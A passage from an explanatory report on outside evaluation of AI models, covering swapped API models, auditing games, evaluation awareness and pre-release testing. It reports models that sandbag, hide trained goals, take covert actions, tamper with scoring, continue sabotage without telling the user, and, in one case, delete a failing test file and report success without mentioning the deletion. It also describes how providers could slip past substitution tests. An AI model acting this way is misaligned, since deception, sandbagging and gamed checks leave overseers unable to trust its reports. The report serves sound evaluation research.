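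These rates count wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not as a share of all questions. Suppose one model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half the rest. Its rate is 50 per cent, but it gives wrong answers to only 5 per cent of all questions. A model that answers half the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest has a much lower rate but gives slightly more wrong answers, 5.5 per cent of the total. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, so a customer using a faster, cheaper setting may see a different rate.

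### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

An accurate rate may describe a different model from the one people use. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download. In the announcement, Meta cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score ranked Maverick second.

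But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", which its small print described as optimised for conversation. People who ran the released model noticed that its answers were plainer than those on the leaderboard, which tended to be long and full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It then added the released version, which ranked 32nd. The visitors' votes were genuine, but Meta's use of the score depended on the tested model being the same as the released one, which it was not. Outsiders could show this quickly because they had the released weights.

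Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of LMArena by researchers from several institutions, including Cohere, whose models LMArena ranks. They found that LMArena had let some developers test many versions of their models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4.

Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If chance typically moves each score by 10 points (one standard error), the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested for noise by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received scores 17 points apart. LMArena disputed several of the findings. It said that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that one developer doing so was not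 unfair to the others. This answers a complaint about equal treatment, but readers still need to know how many variants were tested to produce a published score.

### How to test for a swapped model

Meta disclosed its experimental version in small print, but a company that hosts someone else's model might disclose nothing. Many firms sell API access to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. These firms can save money by quietly running a smaller model or by using quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

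Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5 per cent of the time. A hidden instruction could also make a model claim another identity. Comparing answers word for word is also unreliable. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to API services and to their own copies of the same models, with random variation switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

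Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the overall pattern of replies instead. The tester chooses 25 prompts and collects about 10 replies to each from the API, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

D = (average matches within the API's replies) + (average matches within the trusted copy's replies) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

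If both sets come from the same model, replies match as often between the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. Suppose two replies from the same source share 12 tokens on average, but a reply from the API and one from the trusted copy share 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could produce so large a value, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates D each time. If the real D is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

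With 250 replies from each source, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions a median of 77.4 per cent of the time. It was much weaker at detecting weights stored in 16-bit instead of 32-bit format. When Gao and colleagues tried it on pairs of different models, it always distinguished them except within the Llama family, where it sometimes succeeded only about three-quarters of the time.

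In the summer of 2024, "Model Equality Testing" tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag one or two of 31 endpoints serving the original weights, so chance is very unlikely to account for 11. But a difference doesn't prove cheating, since a provider might have added a watermark or misconfigured the endpoint.

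A provider that wanted to avoid detection could use a substitute model for only some replies. Cai and colleagues found that when 20 per cent of replies came from a quantised model, the test flagged the mixture about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for partial swaps. The tester sends 200 ordinary requests and uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers choose different settings, which can make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the test adjusts for this before counting the replies that still look very unusual. It flags the provider if there are more of these than honest settings would produce.

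The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent across the 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that advertised Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but used another model for 10 per cent of its replies.

| Model used for 10% of replies | Detected with 200 requests | Detected with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
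| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, hosted by a third party | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by its developer | 0% | 0% |

These results are for replies of up to 400 tokens at the provider's default settings. The low detection rate in the last row is a serious gap, because the previous version of a model is an obvious substitute. Raising the share of swapped replies to 25 per cent lifted detection to only 7 per cent. Hidden instructions can also cause the test to report a swap that didn't happen. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 per cent of trials with short replies and 99 per cent with longer ones.

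A cooperative provider could offer stronger proof by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. Users would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Cai and colleagues found that running a model this way reduced total output by less than 3 per cent when a server handled 64 requests at once.

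### When only the company has the model

All these statistical tests need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, only OpenAI can supply one, so an outsider can compare the API's outputs only with its earlier outputs. This can show that the model changed, but not whether OpenAI was running the advertised model to begin with.

Repeatedly checking whether a model has changed has become cheap. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and tracked the log-probabilities. This method detected changes as small as one step of further training. They estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at the prices for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But the method needs log-probabilities, which were returned by only 23 per cent of the endpoints they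 could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers.

Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method detects changes to a model using only the text of its replies. With random variation set as low as possible, a model nearly always picks its likeliest next token, so a small change in the weights usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks. The tester finds inputs that produce these near-ties by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. On most commercial APIs, finding enough of these inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring them costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

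Neither method shows whether a change affects safety. If a method flags a change, the tester has a reason to repeat the safety tests, and if it flags none, that is reasonable evidence that an earlier result still applies to the endpoint the tester monitored.

### Terms of service and the proposed safe harbour

Testers also need the company's permission. To find out how well a model's safeguards work, a tester has to try to get round them, but AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid this, and companies can suspend accounts for it. In early 2024 the image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been working with Gary Marcus to show that its system reproduced scenes from films. Such bans can also distort the evidence, because the people who find the most problems may lose access first.

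In March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. They also asked for protection against account suspensions. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and researchers who lost their accounts could appeal. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

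Several companies already protected some security research or paid for reports of flaws, but they generally kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Companies have reason to want testers vetted, since a request for help with a nerve agent looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a poisoner. The proposal includes vetting, and this concern doesn't justify leaving the decision to the company whose product is being tested. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, although exactly which activities it covered remained unclear.

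Researchers also asked the US government for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from other sources, such as companies' terms of service. An exemption would not have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts.

Restrictions on access can lead researchers to use resellers whose products they can't verify. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to customers in some countries, including China, and official prices are too high for some students. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services, which it calls shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 research papers. The study tested 24 endpoints at three of these services. Eleven failed a check that uses a model's replies to identify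 it, and three more differed substantially from the official model. A failed check suggests, but does not prove, that the service substituted a different model.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API, but about 37 per cent through the shadow APIs. In safety tests, some shadow endpoints scored as less harmful than the official models and others as nearly twice as harmful. A researcher who relied on one could therefore judge a model safe or unsafe without ever having tested it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose which endpoint they used and, where they can, verify it.

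### What open weights add

Someone who downloads a model's weights can settle many of these questions directly. Two researchers can hash their files to confirm that they have identical weights. They can also choose the system prompt, leave out filters and routers, and read the full chain of thought. Nobody can suspend their access, whereas once a company retires a closed model, no outsider can repeat an earlier test.

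Open weights also allow stronger tests of absence claims, because an evaluator can train away a model's refusals without needing permission. A company that sells fine-tuning through an API can reject the training data or filter the resulting model. With open weights, evaluators can also investigate why a model behaves as it does. According to Faisal, the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. Researchers could train copies of one of these models in different ways and measure which copies cheated less. Outsiders cannot do that with GPT-6.2 Astra, so they cannot independently determine why its cheating rate is so low.

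Open weights often make absence claims about safeguards harder to support. Anyone can remove a filter or train away a refusal, so a developer cannot credibly claim that its model will never help an attacker if the original version has the necessary knowledge. Published weights also do not verify most process claims or, as the 11 Llama endpoints showed, establish what a hosting company is running.

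## Experiments that gave auditors different levels of access

An evaluator who finds nothing wrong with a closed model usually can't tell whether more access would have changed the result. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which a red team trains a flaw into a model and a blue team looks for it without knowing what it is. Because the red team knows the flaw, researchers can check which methods find it and which raise false alarms.

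### A hidden goal and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the best-known game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden goal was to exploit the biases of a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. If a reward model gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, a model could raise its score by adding chocolate to every recipe, whether or not the user wanted it. The red team trained its model on documents that described such biases, trained it to exploit them, and then trained it not to admit this when questioned.

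Three of the four blue teams discovered the goal, using a mixture of behavioural tests, interpretability tools (which analyse a model's internal activity) and searches of the training data. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data and failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, says success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

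A team that can only question the model may notice odd answers, such as a recipe with an unwanted ingredient, but the model won't explain them, and the answers alone don't suggest that a reward model is involved. A team with the training data can search it for the same oddity and find a document describing the cause.

The game is still weak evidence about access in general. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance of it being the team with the least access. The losing team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show whether the weights alone would have been enough. The training data was also unusually helpful, since a company's real training data is vastly larger and would not normally include a description of the model's hidden flaw.

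### Models that underperform on purpose

Tests of dangerous abilities assume that the model is performing as well as it can. If the model hides an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, a false claim that it lacks that ability can look well supported. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, tested whether auditors could catch models that did this.

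The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse on certain tests than they could, unless the input contained a secret signal. The signal allowed the red team to prove that the two models still had the ability. The other three models were not trained to underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd, harmless behaviors to confuse the auditors.

The blue team of three or four people had access to the models' weights throughout. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

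| Model | What the red team had done | Confidence after phase one | Confidence after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to underperform on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to underperform on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Left its abilities intact | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Left its abilities intact | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Left its abilities intact | 95% | 95% |

The team was counted as right about a model if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for a sandbagger, or at 50 per cent or less for an honest model. It was right about one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. Declaring all five honest would have been right about three. Taylor and colleagues think that the scoring rules led the team to exaggerate its confidence, so the percentages are less informative than the verdicts.

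Black-box methods did badly. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its deliberate mistakes looked like ordinary ones, and the blue team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for use. Yew was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected such a large model to do better and mistook its weakness for sandbagging. Changing the prompts didn't help either, because some honest models improved as much as the sandbaggers, even when the added text was unrelated to the task.

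The main white-box method was a probe, a simple formula for detecting a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. The probes gave raised readings for Cedar on many tests, more consistently than for any other model. But Baobab and Oak both overused double negatives, which caused false alarms, and the team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them. White-box access had given the auditors a correct clue about Cedar that they had no way to confirm.

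The most effective method was training a suspect model on one correct answer from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose so sharply that the team changed its verdict. It ran out of time before it could train Yew at all or train Oak on the hacking test. Later analysis found that a single example raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points.

However, training also improved honest models. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100 per cent because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access can reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, and in this experiment it removed one of three false alarms.

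Training on one correct example of a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that task. An evaluator could therefore report the higher score without determining whether the model had been sandbagging, which is enough for many safety decisions. This method requires fine-tuning, which a company can offer without sharing the weights, and a correct example of the right task. Training on other tasks did not raise Oak's hacking score, and nobody may be able to write a correct example for an open-ended research problem. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that had developed sandbagging by itself might be harder to correct than one deliberately trained to do it.

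Auditors do much better when a model makes little effort to hide. In a practice game with simpler models, the same blue team used black-box methods to identify one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses to audit models before release. A person working with an AI auditor caught all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared both harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their actions, so the result supports only the claim that an audit would catch open sabotage.

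### When white-box tools did not help

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can replay the hidden-goal game as often as researchers like. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also used AI agents to compare auditing tools on a much larger scale.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into a model, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models. An AI investigator could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on every model with every tool.

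With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, with success rates of 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. Each used a second AI model to write varied inputs, ran them and returned the results. One tool had the audited model continue plain text instead of replying to a user. Another had it write the user's side of a conversation, which sometimes revealed what its training had covered.

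White-box tools helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. A tool meant to make models more honest reduced the success rate across all models from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, because the models began admitting to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

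Some of this may reflect the investigator's ability more than the tools. One hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A white-box tool provided a good clue by detecting internal activity related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable investigator might have followed the clue.

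"Black-box" access in this experiment also includes more than most customers get. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that having a model continue a half-written user message goes beyond standard API access, although it requires no view of the model's internal activity. *AuditBench* therefore supports giving evaluators more control over a model's inputs, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary account is enough. The experiment also did not penalize wrong guesses, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. None of its tools searched the training data, although such searches had been very useful in the hidden-goal game.

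Knowing what to look for can matter more than the choice of tool. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular person or group under certain conditions. Black-box audits missed this when the auditors didn't know whom the models favoured. When the auditors knew both the beneficiary and the conditions, they saw the behaviour in 40 to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. But the smallest model also looked loyal in 70 per cent of conversations before this training, so the auditors still needed a copy without the training for comparison.

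### Why queries cannot measure evaluation awareness

An audit can also fail because the model recognises that it is being audited. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on an advanced model because the model so often said it was being tested.

To measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested, an evaluator has to change that recognition and keep everything else the same. This is hard to do with queries. An evaluator can make a test more realistic, for instance by adding old emails and a plausible company name, but the model may then behave differently because the task has changed.

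Apollo Research and OpenAI avoided this problem in 2025 by editing the chain of thought of OpenAI's model o3. They counted covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. When o3 had reasoned that it might be in a test, it took covert actions 13.2 per cent of the time, and removing that reasoning raised the rate to 24.2 per cent. When o3 had not reasoned about tests, the rate was 24.5 per cent, and inserting such reasoning lowered it to 18.6 per cent. These figures come from Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports effects in the same directions.

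An evaluator who saw only the 13.2 per cent figure would have underestimated by almost half how often o3 acted covertly when its reasoning contained no thoughts of a test. When the researchers removed such thoughts, the rate rose almost to that of cases that never had them, which suggests that the thoughts caused most of the difference. Inserting them closed only about half the gap. The researchers' text may have influenced o3 less than its own reasoning did, or the edits may have disrupted the reasoning in other ways.

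The same project trained o3 to avoid covert actions, which reduced their rate from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model was also more likely to recognise tests. In conversations that resembled real use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI says the two results are not directly comparable and that it doesn't fully understand the difference. An outsider who saw only the 0.4 per cent could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

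Apollo Research could investigate this because OpenAI gave it limited access to o3's hidden chain of thought during the project. To repeat the experiment, an evaluator would also have to edit the reasoning and make the model continue from the edited version.

One version of this experiment needs only queries. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation. Almost all the models then more often mentioned that they were being tested, and their bias fell sharply. The paper concludes that hidden awareness of being tested probably didn't cause the original bias, since a model that already knew it was being tested would have had no reason to react to the note.

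That is a reasonable argument against constant awareness of being tested, but not against occasional awareness. If a model recognised the test in a third of its runs, the note could still change its behaviour in the other two-thirds. The experiment measures the effect of telling a model that it is in a test, but it can't measure how often the model reaches that conclusion unprompted, especially when the company provides only a summary of the model's reasoning.

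### Reading awareness from internal activity

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of this in six open-weight models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues, with one prompt in each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers and calculated

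v = average of (activity for "real user" − activity for "AI evaluator")

This gives a direction in the space of possible activity, and a new prompt's score is how far its activity lies along that direction. A low score means the prompt resembles the evaluator prompts. At the best layer of each model, a real conversation scored higher than a test question more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

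The models rarely mentioned tests, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies contained no sign of test awareness. The internal score poorly predicted which replies would contain one, as the correlation never exceeded 0.19 and in four of the six models was no better than for a random direction. But when the researchers pushed the activity of four models towards the evaluator side, three of them mentioned tests more often, so the direction had some influence on what those three wrote.

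The probe may be detecting something simpler than awareness of being tested, such as a question's resemblance to an exam question. Heidari and colleagues took their test questions from published benchmarks and their real conversations from chatbot users, and the two differ in style.

Anthropic made a similar measurement on a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, using an activation verbalizer, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into a short text description. In one simulated conversation, the model played a cooking assistant instructed to secretly promote sponsors' products. Nothing in its replies suggested that it suspected a test, but the verbalizer's description included "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity".

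After removing conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, Anthropic checked each of the model's turns for signs that the model was aware of being evaluated. It found none in 83.0 per cent of turns and could not classify 9.4 per cent. Only the model's internal activity suggested awareness in 6.5 per cent, only its words did in 0.8 per cent, and both did in 0.3 per cent.

Apollo Research cites the 6.5 and 0.8 per cent figures as evidence that evaluators need white-box access. These figures exclude turns that showed both signs. Including those turns gives a fairer comparison of 6.8 per cent for internal activity and 1.1 per cent for words. Examining internal activity found about six times as many cases, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test. One likely reason is that Anthropic applied the verbalizer only at the start of each turn, so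 it could miss suspicions that arose later. An evaluator would do best to examine both internal activity and words.

False alarms don't seem to explain the internal result. In about 2,700 turns of real use by Anthropic's staff, mostly from ordinary coding sessions, the verbalizer suggested awareness in only seven (0.3 per cent). But Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

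Anthropic then tested whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. In an earlier version of the model, it suppressed the internal patterns associated with tests and repeated its audits. The model became moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, it misbehaved less than the older Claude Opus 4.6 did normally. Suppressing unrelated patterns had smaller effects or none, which suggests that the change was not just a side effect of interfering with the model.

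Together with the o3 results, this suggests that evaluation awareness can seriously distort some measurements and barely affect others. Apollo Research says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That assumption is a sensible precaution when an evaluator has no way to check, but it overstates what the evidence shows.

Models' awareness of being evaluated seems likely to remain a problem. Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5 also shows significant awareness and does not always put it into words. OpenAI warns that models' reasoning about oversight may not stay readable in the chain of thought, which would make evaluators more dependent on measurements of the models' internals.

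### The case for white-box access, two years on

Casper and colleagues made the general case for deeper access in January 2024, when nearly all known outside tests of closed models were black-box. Some companies opposed giving auditors more access. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

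Casper and colleagues replied that black-box audits have weaknesses besides finite sampling. The auditor's choice of inputs biases the result, and a model's explanations of its own decisions often don't match how it reached them. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search directly for inputs that cause failures. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model normally doesn't show. And if interpretability tools revealed how a model works, they could provide positive evidence that it lacks a particular flaw.

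The later experiments best support the part of this argument about fine-tuning, since a single training example exposed Cedar after 160 person-hours of other methods had failed. The case for outside-the-box access also looks strong, because training data was so useful in the hidden-goal game.

The experiments in this section did not directly test gradient-based searches for harmful inputs. Much of the 2024 evidence for such searches came from image-recognition systems, where an attacker can adjust each pixel slightly. Text can't be changed in such small steps, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive.

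Interpretability has been more disappointing. In *AuditBench*, it helped with the easiest models but hindered the investigator on the hardest. In the sandbagging game, it produced a correct warning that the auditors couldn't distinguish from a false one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists the ability to work on any model, whatever its internal design, as an advantage of black-box audits. White-box tools often need careful adjustment for each model, and an outside evaluator may not have time for that before a release.

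Anthropic was more confident that Mythos Preview had recognised a test when its probe and its verbalizer both flagged the same conversation. An evaluator using such tools can find evidence that a model recognises tests or is hiding something, but finding nothing is still far from the positive evidence of safety that Casper and colleagues hoped for.

Some questions can only be answered with white-box access. During training, Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anyone with the logs could see what it had done, but only its internal activity suggested it had registered that a grader might penalise the deletion. Anthropic did not test whether this influenced its actions.

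Apollo Research now asks companies to give outside evaluators access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards, and internal activity. It wants outsiders to be able to suppress evaluation awareness if a company does so in its own tests. Apollo Research carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome. The request for equal access is still hard to fault, because an evaluator who can't repeat a measurement behind a company's safety claim can't independently confirm the result.

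AISI and the *AuditBench* researchers released their models, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat their experiments and try new tools on the models. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the measurements on Mythos Preview without the company's help.

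## Short tests of AI models before release

Outside evaluators usually test a closed AI model in the last days or weeks before its release. The company gives them API access to a nearly finished version under a confidentiality agreement. It then summarises the results in its system card, the safety report it publishes with the model.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates OpenAI's use of external pre-release tests to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. One of the first evaluators was ARC Evals, which later became METR. It found that early versions of GPT-4 were not effective at copying themselves to new computers and gathering resources without human help. But ARC Evals could not fine-tune those versions, and OpenAI released a later, more capable one.

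### What evaluators have had to work with

METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is METR's estimate of how long it would take a skilled person. The table compares METR's tests of three OpenAI models. The details for o3 and GPT-5 come from OpenAI's system cards, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR (2026).

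| | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 days | 3 weeks | Not stated in METR's post |
| Version | Earlier checkpoints | The reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking | The final checkpoint, and one without refusals or filters |
| Hidden chain of thought | No | In some tests | Yes |
| Information from OpenAI | Some internal test results, with context | All the key background METR asked for | A set-up guide, other test scores, internal incidents and answers to a risk questionnaire |
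| Time horizon | About 1 hour 30 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | No reliable figure |

METR could catch o3 cheating without seeing its chain of thought. In one task, to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately underperforming, but noted that the model's outputs might not reveal this.

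METR could check GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI, an automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. People who read some of the reasoning found that it sometimes addressed whether the model was being tested, and once correctly identified the METR task the model was working on.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Three of its specialists spent about 22 hours talking to them, according to SecureBio (2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to several checkpoints and a version OpenAI calls "railfree", which has no filters and has not learned to refuse. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for both tests.

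Government institutes in Britain and the United States also had early access to o3, and OpenAI lists separate tests of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities by each institute. Britain's AISI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its full chain of thought. OpenAI reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. This is strong evidence that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has a foothold. But with only ten attempts, its true success rate on the exercise could plausibly be from 35 to 93 per cent.

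AISI also placed GPT-5.6 Sol partway through research tasks in which sabotage had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage about 1 per cent of the time. In 76 per cent of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its chain of thought but did not disclose it to the user.

### The assumptions that OpenAI confirmed for GPT-5

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead them about its abilities, or survive on its own outside human control. Its time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes seemed far too short for any of these. But the measurement could have been misleading in ways that METR could not detect with more prompts, so METR asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions, which METR called an "assurance checklist".

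OpenAI said that its training had put no direct pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. METR needed to know this because a model penalised in training for any mention of cheating might learn to cheat without mentioning it, and 789 clean transcripts would then be very weak evidence of honesty.

OpenAI also said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that it knew of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance. If its engineers had built a tool that let GPT-5 complete two-day tasks, METR's measurement would have been accurate for METR's own set-up but would have seriously underestimated what the model could do inside OpenAI.

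OpenAI said that the measured abilities matched what it expected from the amount of computing used in training, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. These statements gave METR some protection against an error in its own tests.

METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that these answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading, but it did not have the training records needed to check the answers. That November, METR used a similar list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model, and stated that it had not independently verified the answers and was assuming they were true. Its conclusions about both models therefore depend on OpenAI having told the truth.

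The answers still have some value, because a specific statement can later turn out to be false, which would embarrass the company. But that value depends heavily on the wording. "No direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure, and a tool that improved performance by half might not count as a drastic improvement. Readers have only summaries of the answers. Lucas Sato of METR said that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning from its GPT-5 report, and that the redactions did not affect its conclusions.

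### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

A model that fails a task may still succeed with better instructions, better tools or more attempts. OpenAI therefore describes both its own test results for GPT-5.6 Sol and those of outside evaluators as a lower bound on what the model can do.

One of OpenAI's own tests shows how easily a small number of attempts can miss an ability. ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a computer, had to gain extra privileges on a small simulated network. It failed all 16 attempts that OpenAI reported at its release. When OpenAI later ran 30 attempts, the model succeeded once. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, the chance of 16 failures in a row was

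(29/30)^16 ≈ 0.58

The first test was therefore more likely to miss the ability than to find it. OpenAI would have needed 89 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A success rate of 1 in 30 could still matter, since an attacker who can retry cheaply would need only 30 attempts on average to succeed. For this reason, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success.

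Giving a model more computing power for each attempt can have a similar effect. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the test did not establish an upper limit.

The software that connects a model to its tools also affects test results. Using METR's own software, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the estimate was under an hour, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks. An evaluator who had tested the model only in Codex might have underestimated its time horizon by almost two-thirds.

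Refusals can hide a model's ability completely. GPT-5.5 refused so many of SecureBio's protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. Some refusals were also misleading. In one task, the model said in every run that it was refusing, but often then supplied part of what it had refused.

SecureBio got a clearer answer from GPT-5.6 Sol because it could test the railfree version. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the version intended for release refused outright. The railfree version got past a commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

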